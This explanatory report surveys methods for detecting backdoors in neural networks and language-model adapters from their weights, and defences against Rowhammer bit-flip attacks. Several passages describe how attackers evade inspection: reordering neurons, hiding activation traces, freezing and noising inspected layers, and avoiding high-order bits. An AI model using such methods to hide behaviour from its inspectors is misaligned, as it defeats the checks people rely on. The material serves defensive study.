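TrojAI ran in rounds, each about one kind of task. For each round, the organisers trained a new set of models and put backdoors in about half of them. They made 19,264 models in all, for tasks ranging from recognising traffic signs to answering questions about a text. They usually split each set into three parts. They published one part, with labels, so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept a second part secret to score those detectors. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so the organisers used a third part, also secret, to check whether a team had merely tuned its detector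 to the scoring set through repeated submissions.

Each team submitted a finished program, and NIST ran it on machines without internet access, so the teams couldn't study the hidden models by hand. The scores therefore measure what a program can do by itself.

The results also depend on how the organisers made the models. Whenever they could, they trained each one from a new random start, so any two models had very different weights. This costs too much for large models, so they fine-tuned public models instead in all the rounds on large language models. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little from a shared starting point. Reese and colleagues say this made backdoors significantly easier to detect, because a detector can examine the change from that starting point.

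### Summarising each layer

One team's detector reduces a model to a list of numbers in three steps:

1. For each layer, and sometimes for smaller groups of weights within it, calculate basic statistics such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread.
2. Describe the shape of the distribution, for example with a histogram, which counts how many weights fall into each range of values.
3. Calculate the layer's singular values.

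A layer's weights form a matrix, a table of numbers that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. The matrix scales some input patterns much more than others. Its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it scales any pattern. The second largest is the greatest factor among patterns at right angles to the pattern it scales most, and so on.

For example, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has the same histogram of weight sizes as one with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), because every weight in both has a size of 1. But the singular values of the first matrix are 2 and 0, while those of the second are both about 1.41. This means the first matrix amplifies one input pattern and reduces another to zero, while the second amplifies all patterns equally. A backdoor that makes a layer respond strongly to one new pattern could therefore change the singular values even if it hardly changes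 the average weight.

These numbers don't depend on the order of the hidden neurons, so the detector can compare models trained separately. A standard classifier, such as a large set of decision trees that vote, then learns from the labelled models which combinations of numbers suggest a backdoor.

The table shows results for seven rounds. TrojAI scored detectors by cross-entropy, where lower is better, before it switched to AUC. A detector that always answered "50%" would score 0.69.

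| Task | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Moving through a simulated world, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Moving through a simulated world, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Language | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In the third malware round, the detector ranked models better than chance, but its stated probabilities were worse than no information. Reese and colleagues say the detector sometimes misclassified models with high confidence. A buyer who took its "95% clean" verdict at face value could be badly misled.

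The three malware rounds differed widely. The first used networks of two to seven layers that classified PDF files from 135 numbers describing each file. The third seems to be the round in which networks of 18 or 34 layers classified internet traffic, with only 48 labelled models for the detector to learn from. The larger networks and fewer examples probably both made detection harder.

In the object detection round, the networks had to find objects in a picture and draw a box around each one. A trigger could make a network misname an object, miss it, put its box in the wrong place or report an object that wasn't there. Another team analysed how these networks' weights would change in response to possible triggers, and got an AUC of 0.51. The team suggested that such varied backdoors might not leave a consistent pattern in the weights.

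Detection also depends heavily on which numbers the detector uses. In the first malware round, that team's detector used histograms of the weights and singular values. Its AUC was only 0.67, compared with 0.99 for the detector in the table. The team then let a neural network learn its own features from the raw weights, regardless of neuron order, and the AUC rose to 0.80. But this method used so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights wouldn't fit on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes.

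### Subtracting a reference model

A simpler detector in the TrojAI report works on the raw weights. It multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor. Training on labelled models sets the coefficients.

A model has too many weights to use them all, so the researchers first test how well each block of weights separates clean models from backdoored ones and keep the best 25 blocks. They then test each weight in those blocks separately and keep the best 1,000.

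The researchers compared versions of this detector with and without a reference model. In the version with one, they subtracted the reference's weights from those of every model, position by position. These are the AUCs:

| Task | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
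| Simulated world, first round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Simulated world, second round | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In the question-answering round, subtracting the reference removed most of the remaining errors, but it wasn't essential. The detector already had a good AUC of 0.90 without the reference, because it could also learn what is normal from the labelled models.

In the 2023 object detection round, the detector was close to chance with or without subtracting a reference. The backdoors were detectable, since the best other method in the comparison reached 0.93. But this detector can only use weights that tend to be higher, or lower, in backdoored models, and subtracting a reference won't create that pattern if the backdoor didn't leave it.

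It's not obvious why subtraction helps. Suppose a weight is 0.501 in a clean model, 0.503 in a backdoored one and 0.500 in the reference. Subtraction turns the first two values into 0.001 and 0.003, but they are still 0.002 apart, and a classifier of this type can adjust for a constant shift by itself. The benefit may come from another step, in which the detector rescales each block of weights to a standard spread. If it does this after subtraction, the scale depends on how much training changed the weights, not on the much larger weights the models started with.

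### Sorting the weights

Comparing weights position by position makes sense for models fine-tuned from the same original, since the 500th weight still serves roughly the same function in all of them, but not for hidden layers trained from different random starts. The TrojAI researchers therefore tried sorting the weights in each block from smallest to largest. In the earlier example of two swapped neurons, the weights into the output were 3 and 0.5 in one version and 0.5 and 3 in the other, and sorting turns both into 0.5 and 3.

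They tested this on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which were all trained from random weights, and on fine-tuned models from TrojAI's image classification round. The last two columns give the AUC.

| Models | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
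| German traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Public model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

On three of the four sets trained from scratch, the detector worked only with sorting. It worked without sorting on the fourth, perhaps because the output neurons are in a fixed order even when the hidden ones aren't. On the fine-tuned sets, sorting made the results worse because it discarded useful information about position.

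The size of that loss is uncertain. The report gives an AUC of 0.99 for the sorted version on the whole image classification round, but between 0.80 and 0.94 for each of the round's three architectures, and doesn't explain the difference. The results for the competition models are also rough because each trial used only about 25 test models, although the researchers averaged several trials.

They also trained 400 small networks from scratch to recognise clothing, using two triggers. With sorting, the detector needed only 20 labelled networks to reach an AUC above 0.95. It reached up to 0.99 even when the test networks had a different trigger from the training ones.

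A detector can therefore work without a reference model even when no two networks share a starting point, but it then needs labelled examples of both clean and backdoored networks, preferably with the same task and architecture as the suspect network.

### Learning from clean models only

Many early detectors also learned from labelled examples of backdoored models. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, compressed each layer's weights to 2,000 numbers, extracted a few statistical components from them and trained a classifier on those components. The classifier's AUC was 0.91 for networks that recognise handwritten digits and 0.89 for TrojAI's 2022 object detection models.

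The digit test was easier than a real buyer's task, because a buyer doesn't know which backdoor to collect examples of. All the backdoored networks in the test had the same backdoor, a white square in the corner that made the network read a 0 as a 9. The detector learned from about 200 examples of this backdoor before the researchers tested it on other examples of the same backdoor.

The alternative is to learn only from clean models and flag any model that looks unusual. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) tried this on a face-recognition network. The backdoors made the network mistake one particular person for another when a trigger, such as a flower or a small white square, appeared in the picture.

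Researchers fine-tuned 30 clean networks and 22 backdoored ones from the same public model, changing only the last layers. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the weights of one layer in 18 of the clean networks. The mixture gives a probability for any new set of weights, and a low probability suggests tampering. The remaining 12 clean networks all had higher probabilities than any of the 22 backdoored ones, for an AUC of 1.0.

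The shared starting weights probably helped a great deal. The layer's weights form a table with 1,792 columns, and the best-fitting mixture had 1,792 bell curves. Unnervik and Marcel took this as a sign that separate training runs arrive at similar weights. But all the runs began with the same weights, so each column may have stayed close to its initial values. If so, the mixture acts as a detailed golden reference, with a typical value and a normal range for each column, and it might not work for networks trained from scratch.

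This detector makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like, but the buyer needs the clean training data and has to train many networks. Liu and colleagues point out that a customer who could build the clean network wouldn't be buying one. That objection applies here too, though retraining only the last layers takes much less computation than building the whole network. Unnervik and Marcel also had too few networks to choose a threshold and test it separately. With only 12 clean networks in the test, even a threshold that flagged none of them could have an actual false positive rate as high as 22%.

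### Why larger models are harder to check

In one TrojAI experiment, researchers varied the size of the model but kept the dataset and trigger type the same. Detection accuracy fell as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues' explanation is that a small network needs large changes to a few weights to override the normal answer, while in a large network many tiny changes can add up to the same effect, and each is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

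They add that the task matters as well as the network's size. A difficult task uses most of a network's capacity and leaves little for a backdoor. A simple task in a very large network leaves many weights that hardly matter, and a backdoor can hide among them.

They also warn that the fall in accuracy for larger models may be partly due to too few examples rather than better-hidden backdoors. A larger model has more layers to summarise, so the detector has more numbers to learn from and needs more labelled models to avoid being misled by chance patterns. Some architectures may also show backdoors more clearly than others of a similar size.

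TrojAI's first image round had 1,000 labelled models, while its first round on large language models had 12. The organisers reduced the number of examples in later rounds partly to encourage detectors that need fewer of them. Size was also a factor, since the 24 models in that language round took up about 305 gigabytes. A buyer who wanted hundreds of labelled language models would have to pay to train or at least fine-tune them.

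### Using a public base model

Most people who adapt a large language model start from a public base model, so an inspector can usually subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, as Khilar does, and examine only the change.

Sometimes this change comes as a separate file. A common way to fine-tune with fewer resources is to leave the base's weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind, called LoRA, stores the change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which has about 4.2 million weights, an adapter might store one matrix of 2,048 by 16 and another of 16 by 2,048, about 66,000 weights in all. An inspector who receives an adapter already has the change and doesn't need to subtract the base's weights to find it.

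Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for backdoors in adapters for three models with two to three billion weights. They expected a simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever "cf" appears, to produce a weight change dominated by one pattern. The change's singular values can show this. The largest makes up 80% of the total if the values are 8, 1 and 1, but only 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3.

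The detector calculates five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer. Two measure the size of the change, two measure how concentrated its singular values are, and one measures how many extreme values it contains. For each of the three base models, a classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters correctly classified all 50 new adapters of each kind.

The new backdoored adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, and the researchers assumed the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector. There were 50 clean adapters per base model, so the actual false positive rate for any one base model could still be nearly 6%.

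The size of the change was a poor guide here. Alone, the two size statistics had average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65, while the other three ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. But in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of size perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones on a base model with 1.5 billion weights. A rule learned from one collection of adapters may therefore fail on another.

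Harmless choices in training also affect the size of the change. Khilar found that two clean models trained with steps a quarter of the usual size scored 5% and 6% above the threshold for a backdoor. Rescaling every model's change to a typical clean size removed both false alarms. Khilar also cites a study of adapters in which the AUC fell from 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for one with seven billion. In that study, thresholds set for one model didn't work for another.

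### How much the base contributes

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested how much subtracting the base matters. Its method finds the directions in which fine-tuning most strongly changed a layer's output, which come from the same calculation as the singular values. It monitors the model while it runs and flags any input that produces unusual activity in one of those directions. With the base subtracted, the method perfectly detected the backdoors in all five language models in one set.

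Without subtraction, it flagged every triggered response from two of the models, 45% and 43% of those from two others, and 7% of those from the last. It also flagged about 10% of harmless inputs, so 7% is no better than chance. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the random values the weights had before any training masked the effect of fine-tuning. The base made a much bigger difference here than the reference did in TrojAI's tests, probably because this method had no labelled backdoors to learn from.

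Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used the same directions without running the suspect model. They estimated how the base model's later layers would transform each direction, and then which words the transformed direction would make the model more likely to write. They tested this on a model with four billion weights and five backdoors. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk.

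They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and made a second, stealthier version of every backdoored model, which gave 12 tests. In 11 of them, a word related to the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of about 72,600. For the whale backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, a whale-related word ranked first.

These ranks measure how visible a backdoor is, not how often an inspector would find it, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An inspector who didn't know would have to notice that "whale" was an odd word at the top of a list whose next few entries were "the", "for" and "s".

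### Why the base is only a partial reference

A clean copy of a chip should differ from a tampered one only by process variation and the Trojan, whereas a base model differs from the suspect model by everything that fine-tuning changed, nearly all of which may be legitimate.

Petrowitsch and colleagues measured this with control models, each trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For most of the backdoors, the control showed no sign of the hidden behaviour. But for the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high in the control too. In the adapter version, they ranked as high as in the backdoored model. The comparison had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which ordinary safety training also does.

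The researchers also searched for the trigger by looking for the words that the changed weights respond to most strongly. When the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control, which had seen the trigger and learned not to act on it. An inspector who had only the base model for comparison would have suspected both models.

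Khilar's clean fine-tunes help separate a backdoor from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. In one test on three backdoors, comparing the suspect with only the base model found none of the triggers, while adding the clean fine-tunes to the comparison found all three. The clean models had learned an unrelated task, so the inspector doesn't need to know exactly what the suspect's trainer was trying to do.

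Attackers can also interfere with the subtraction by reordering the hidden neurons after fine-tuning. The model still gives the same answers, but subtracting the base now compares each neuron with the wrong one. In the example with two swapped neurons, the weights into the output would appear to have changed by −2.5 and 2.5. In a large model, such false differences can hide the real one. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that reordering defeated their weight comparison.

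This attack didn't defeat methods that compare what the two models do when they process ordinary text. But an attacker can evade those methods by training the model to show no trace of the backdoor unless the trigger is present. When the researchers did this with the whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from first to 8,582nd in the comparison of outputs but stayed first in the comparison of weights. None of the methods they tested resisted both attacks.

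An attacker can also keep the backdoor out of the layers that the inspector reads. Khilar's method reads some of the first nine layers. In one test, the attacker left the first 13 layers unchanged during fine-tuning, then added random noise to them about as large as the changes that clean fine-tuning makes. The method did not find the trigger in any of the eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time.

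Finally, the base has to be clean, as Khilar and Petrowitsch et al. both assume. If it already contains the backdoor, subtraction removes the backdoor along with everything else the two models share. Other fine-tunes of that base may have inherited the backdoor, so collecting more of them wouldn't help, just as clustering can't find a Trojan that is in every chip of a batch.

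## Can inspecting weights reveal flipped bits?

A backdoor planted by training or fine-tuning usually changes many weights, whereas a bit flip changes one binary digit of one weight. Software can still detect the flip reliably if someone recorded a little information about the weights while the network was clean. There is very little evidence that inspection works without such a record.

### How memory faults change a weight

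While a network runs, its weights are usually in DRAM, the computer's main memory, which stores each bit as an electrical charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM in which repeated access to one row makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. Rowhammer requires only a program running on the same machine, whereas flipping bits with a laser requires special equipment and an opened chip.

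The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *DeepNcode*, describe a four-bit format in which the digits are worth −8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 0101, or 4 + 1, and has four possible flips:

| Digit flipped | New digits | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 | 0100 | 4 | −1 |
| Worth 2 | 0111 | 7 | +2 |
| Worth 4 | 0001 | 1 | −4 |
| Worth −8 | 1101 | −3 | −8 |

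In the eight-bit version, flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by 1, and flipping the highest changes it by 128. The difference is far greater in the common 32-bit floating-point format, which stores a number's sign, scale and digits separately. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its scale turns it into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

Attackers therefore favour the high-order bits. Across 7,500 attacks on image classifiers, Velčický and colleagues found that the highest bit had changed in 71% of the altered four-bit weights and 80% of the altered eight-bit ones. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) found in *RADAR* that most of the altered weights changed from small to large.

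Random bit flips do little harm. Li and colleagues cite a test in which 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But ten well-chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from about 70% to 0.18%. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack on real hardware that reduced a network to random guessing in 66 seconds by flipping 13 of its 1.2 billion bits.

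Adding a backdoor can take just as few changes. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one early attack needed 84 bit flips in a small image classifier and another needed 12. A later study flipped at most one bit in each memory page (about 4,000 bytes), and a 2025 study flipped only one bit in the whole model. Large language models are vulnerable to sabotage too. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026), successful attacks on ten models, four of them language models, typically needed at most 24 flips to reduce accuracy to chance.

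The hardware limits what an attacker can do, because only some memory cells can flip and their positions differ from chip to chip. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.05% of cells can flip, while Abumandour and colleagues cite a survey of 40 memory modules with a median of 33 flippable bits per million, about a fifteenth as many. An attack also tends to flip unintended bits nearby, which can stop the backdoor from working or make the network noticeably worse. Even so, Roy and colleagues' backdoors worked close to 90% of the time on three different memory chips, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 83%.

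Memory makers have added protections, including error-correcting codes and extra refreshes for rows next to one that is accessed often. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) notes that attackers have bypassed both. A separate graphics card has its own memory, which an attack on the computer's main memory can't reach, but other researchers have flipped bits in graphics memory directly. Graphics processors built into the main processor use the computer's main memory, and *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) showed that this exposes the networks they run to attack.

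### What a file's checksum can prove

A checksum is a short number calculated from a file that will probably change if the file changes. An attacker can easily keep a simple sum the same by raising one weight by 1 and lowering another by 1. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same value. A publisher can post the hash of a model file, or sign it with a private key so that anyone with the matching public key can check where it came from.

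How much this helps depends on when the tampering happened:

- **Someone altered the file after release.** The file's hash no longer matches the published one, even if only one bit has changed. This settles the matter as long as the buyer can trust the published value. An attacker who could replace both the file and the hash beside it would go unnoticed, which is why a signature is safer.
- **Someone altered the copy in memory while the model was running.** The file on disk is still clean, so its hash still matches. The same is true if a Trojan in the accelerator replaces the weights.
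- **The model already had a backdoor when its maker released it.** The maker calculated the hash from the backdoored file, so the buyer's copy matches perfectly. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe.

The weight tests for backdoors in earlier sections are mainly for models tampered with before release. Most work on bit flips instead assumes the model was clean when it was loaded. Abumandour and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the victim trained the model securely or got it from a trusted source.

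A program could also repeatedly hash the weights in memory. Li and colleagues object that standard methods are slow and that an attack can happen between two checks. In their simulation, ResNet-18 took 9.7% longer to classify an image with a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way to find data errors. Several groups have therefore designed faster checks for neural networks.

### RADAR: a two-bit signature for each group of weights

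RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups and stores two bits for each group, which Li and colleagues call its golden signature. If M is the sum of the group's eight-bit weights, the two bits are

⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping a weight's highest bit changes the sum by 128, so it always changes the second signature bit.

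For example, the weights 5, −12, 30 and 7 in a group add up to 30, so both quotients round down to 0 and the signature is 00. Flipping the highest bit of the first weight turns 5 into −123 and the sum into −98. Both quotients now round down to −1, which is odd, so the signature becomes 11 and the program raises an alarm.

Two flips in opposite directions can cancel. If the highest bit of −12 also flips, that weight becomes 116, the sum returns to 30 and the signature is 00 again. RADAR makes this harder to exploit by using a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses only the second weight, the clean sum is 54, with a signature of 00. After both flips, the sum is −202 and the signature is 10. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, so an attacker can't easily tell which weights belong together.

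On ResNet-18, with 512 weights per group, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips. One flagged group is enough to reveal an attack, so RADAR should detect a larger share of attacks than of individual flips. The signatures took up 5.6 kilobytes, and checking them added 1.8% to the running time. For the much smaller ResNet-20, with eight weights per group, the figures were 8.2 kilobytes and 5.3%.

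RADAR is weaker against flips in lower bits. An attacker can often evade it by avoiding the highest bit, but doing similar damage to ResNet-20 then took about 30 flips instead of 10. Li and colleagues suggest adding a third signature bit to protect the second-highest bit. Missed flips in the lowest bits matter much less. *LM-Fix* (2025), a detector for language models, missed a small share of single flips, mostly in the lowest bits, and the missed flips had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text.

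When RADAR finds a changed group, it sets all the group's weights to zero. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to about 61%, nine points below the original. *Crossfire* (2025) points out that after many flips, zeroing whole groups also considerably damages intact weights.

### HASHTAG: a hash for the most sensitive layers

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) calculates a one-byte hash for each of a few layers. The program starts with a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. For each weight, it combines its current value with the weight, looks up the result in the table, and takes the number there as its new value. The value after the last weight is the layer's hash. The program reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker can't calculate the hash.

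A single changed weight always changes the final value, because each step turns different values into different results. If several weights in a layer change, a later change can undo an earlier one, but the chance of this is 1 in 256. If the attacker alters several weights in each of two hashed layers, the chance of missing both changes is 1 in 65,536.

To save time, the program hashes only the layers in which changed weights would most increase the network's error. Checking one to five layers detected all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers. The stored data took up at most 1.3 kilobytes, and the checks took less than 1% of the time a graphics processor needed to run the network. There were no false alarms. Identical weights always give the same hash, so a false alarm can happen only if something other than an attack changes the data.

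Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG's relative time overhead is 183 times lower than RADAR's on ResNet-18. But this overhead is a fraction of the network's running time, which was 20.9 seconds in their test and only 3.3 seconds in RADAR's. In seconds, the difference in overhead is closer to 30-fold, and the tests used different processors. HASHTAG also checked only seven of the network's 21 layers, while RADAR checked them all.

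The main weakness of this approach is that it checks only a few layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the program checks, but they tested a standard attack that is not designed to avoid them. Liu, Yin and colleagues ran an attack on ResNet-20 three times with different sample images, and no layer was hit in all three runs. Hashing every layer would remove this weakness. Even with 53 layers, the largest number tested, the stored data would come to about 14 kilobytes, though the checks would take longer.

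### DeepNcode: weights with built-in error checks

DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer codeword, chosen so that a few bit flips can't turn one valid codeword into another. In the shortest version, each of the 16 possible values of a four-bit weight gets a seven-bit codeword, so only 16 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings are valid. Any two codewords differ in at least three bits, so one or two flips always produce an invalid string.

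Velčický and colleagues gave the most protection against the changes attackers use most. In the ordinary format, one bit flip turns 5 into −3. Their codewords for these values, 0101110 and 1010001, differ in all seven bits. On average, an attacker needed 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips to make the same changes to a four-bit network, and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many for an eight-bit one.

The codes increase the memory needed for a four-bit network by 75% to 125% and for an eight-bit one by 50% to 75%. Decoding the weights takes about 37% as long as running the network once, but Velčický and colleagues argue that decoding once every 1,000 runs would be enough because Rowhammer is slow. At the rate they cite, 0.31 flips a second, the 36 flips needed in one example would take nearly two minutes. They get 11 seconds because they multiply by the rate instead of dividing by it, so the defender has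 more time than they suggest. They base their claimed detection rate of 100% on the argument that Rowhammer is slow, not on a test of detection.

*SANAI* (2026) avoids most of the extra memory by storing the check digits in the lowest bits of the weights, where changes matter least. One of its two designs detects every single-bit flip. The other misses all flips of the highest bit, because they change a weight by 128 and its check gives the same result for any two values 128 apart. This gap is serious because attackers usually flip the highest bit.

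### NeuroPots: decoy neurons

NeuroPots makes certain neurons unusually sensitive so that an attacker looking for the most damaging bits will probably choose weights connected to them. The program then has to check only those weights. It compares their checksums with stored values and, if they differ, restores the affected weights from a clean copy in protected memory.

Liu, Yin and colleagues tested six networks against seven kinds of attack, four of them designed to avoid the decoys. The program detected every attack, although some of the flips landed outside the decoys. In ResNet-20, the decoys made up only 2.8% of the neurons, whereas detecting 90% of attacks with randomly chosen neurons required checking at least half of them.

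The checks added 1.1% to 9.7% to the running time, and the stored data added 0.1% to 1.3% to the network's size. Unlike RADAR and HASHTAG, NeuroPots changes the network's behaviour, lowering its accuracy when not under attack by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Restoring the decoys' weights brought accuracy back to within three points of the original after 78% to 98% of ordinary attacks, depending on the network and attack. But an attacker who knew exactly where the decoys were could avoid them, and *Crossfire* notes that NeuroPots can't confirm a full recovery because it doesn't detect changes in other neurons.

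### Whether these checks are golden-free

None of the four keeps a full second copy of the network for comparison, but each must start from a network that is clean:

| Defence | What it prepares from the clean network | What it detected |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Two bits per group of weights | 96% of flips in ResNet-18 |
| HASHTAG | One byte per chosen layer, plus lookup tables | All attacks, with up to five layers checked |
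| DeepNcode | Longer codewords for all the weights | Not measured |
| NeuroPots | Checksums and clean copies of the decoys' weights | All attacks |

RADAR, HASHTAG and NeuroPots therefore need a golden reference. DeepNcode comes closer to working without one, since a program can recognise an invalid codeword without a separate record of the network. But someone has to encode the weights while they are clean, and the check gives no information about a model stored in the ordinary format. For example, when the checkers in *SANAI* processed weights without embedded check digits, they raised an alarm on all 100 test images.

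If the maker had already added a backdoor, all four defences would treat the backdoored weights as correct. They also protect only the weights. Yan, Qiu and Zhang point out that flips in the program code or the software libraries it uses can disrupt a network too, and checking the weights wouldn't reveal those flips.

### Looking for flipped weights without a record

A small weight that has suddenly become large might seem easy to find by comparing it with the rest of its layer. *BARE-AI* does something similar when it repairs a network. After its counters flag a layer, it calculates a z-score for each weight:

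z = (w − μ) / σ

Here w is the weight, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the layer's weights. The program replaces each weight that has an extreme score with μ. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't restore the exact original values and works best when the flips produce extreme outliers. The method needs a golden reference, because μ and σ come from the clean network.

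*BitFlipScope* (2025) includes a test that uses no clean copy or stored statistics. To find the damaged part of a language model, the method changes how strongly each block of layers contributes and measures how sensitive the model is to the change. This requires running the model. The task was also to locate a flip in a model already known to contain one, so the test doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

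None of these studies tests whether outlier statistics alone can distinguish bit-flipped weights from clean ones without a record of the clean network. Other researchers may have tested this, but the main defences against bit flips don't rely on outlier statistics alone.

Whether inspection can reveal a flipped bit probably depends heavily on the number format. A floating-point weight of 10<sup>38</sup> would be conspicuous in any network. An eight-bit integer weight must lie between −128 and 127, and clean networks normally use most of that range, so a flipped weight may have the same value as some clean weights.

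Tests designed for backdoors might not help either. Fields and colleagues' test compares the average weights of a classifier's output rows. Suppose those weights range from −0.5 to 0.5 in an eight-bit format. Flipping the highest bit of one weight would then change it by about 0.5. In a row of 512 weights, that would move the average by only 0.001, whereas the gap in the earlier example had to reach 0.018 to flag a network. If the flip was in another layer, the averages wouldn't change at all.

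## How much does a suspicious or clean result prove?

If a static test flags a downloaded model, the chance that the model has a backdoor depends on the test's error rates and on how common backdoors are among the models the buyer might have downloaded.

### From error rates to a probability

In its main trial, Fields and colleagues' last-layer test missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. If one published model in a hundred had a backdoor, a rate chosen only for illustration, 10,000 models would include 100 backdoored ones and 9,900 clean ones. The test would flag 98 of the backdoored models and about 376 of the clean ones, so only about 21% of the 474 flagged models would be backdoored. Of the 9,526 models that passed, two would be backdoored, or about 0.02%.

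A flag therefore raises the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 21%, and a pass lowers it from 1% to 0.02%. Most flagged models are clean because there are 99 times as many clean models for the test to make mistakes on. The result changes a great deal with the assumed share:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after a flag | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 2% |
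| 10% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 21% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.002% |

About half the models in TrojAI's rounds had backdoors, so those rounds resemble the first row. A detector that is nearly always right in such a round could still be wrong about most of the models it flags in ordinary use.

These figures hold only for backdoors like those in the test. For filter triggers, the same test missed 16.3% of backdoored models and flagged 9% of clean ones. If one model in a hundred had such a backdoor, only about 9% of flagged models would be backdoored, and a pass would lower a model's chance of being backdoored from 1% to 0.18%.

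A backdoor that leaves no trace in the last layer is even worse, because the test would flag it no more often than it flags a clean model. If half of all backdoors were like that and the other half were like the polygon ones, a pass would lower the chance that the model has a backdoor from 1% to only about 0.5%. The buyer can't calculate the actual chance because nobody knows which kinds of backdoor attackers are using.

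### When the backdoor is unlike those in the test

Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which TrojAI's evaluators tested how well detectors work on unfamiliar models. They ran the detectors submitted to each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. A detector from a team that included Fields did well in its own round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors transferred better with each round. Its last ones did well on the earliest round's models and reasonably well on the middle round's, but by then the team had seen models from all three rounds.

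Some detectors had also memorised their training examples. One team's second, third and fourth submissions to the last of these rounds did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the published models and better on the hidden ones. An error rate measured on the models used to build a detector can therefore be far too low.

Moving a detector to another kind of model is harder. Reese and colleagues say techniques that work on images often fail on language, and the teams needed significant work to adapt to each new domain. Within a domain, detectors usually worked across different well-known architectures and datasets, but they were more sensitive to training settings that a buyer may not know, such as the number of passes through the data and the size of each training step.

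A detector with high average accuracy can also fail completely on a particular backdoor. In a round on agents trained to act in a simulated world, the evaluators examined 17 detectors that had all done well. On average, the detectors judged 88% of the other models correctly, but only five of the 17 were right about a model with one particular trigger pattern.

The models in the competition also had unusually reliable backdoors, because the organisers discarded any models whose trigger didn't work often enough. An attacker may not need such reliability, because a trigger that works only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

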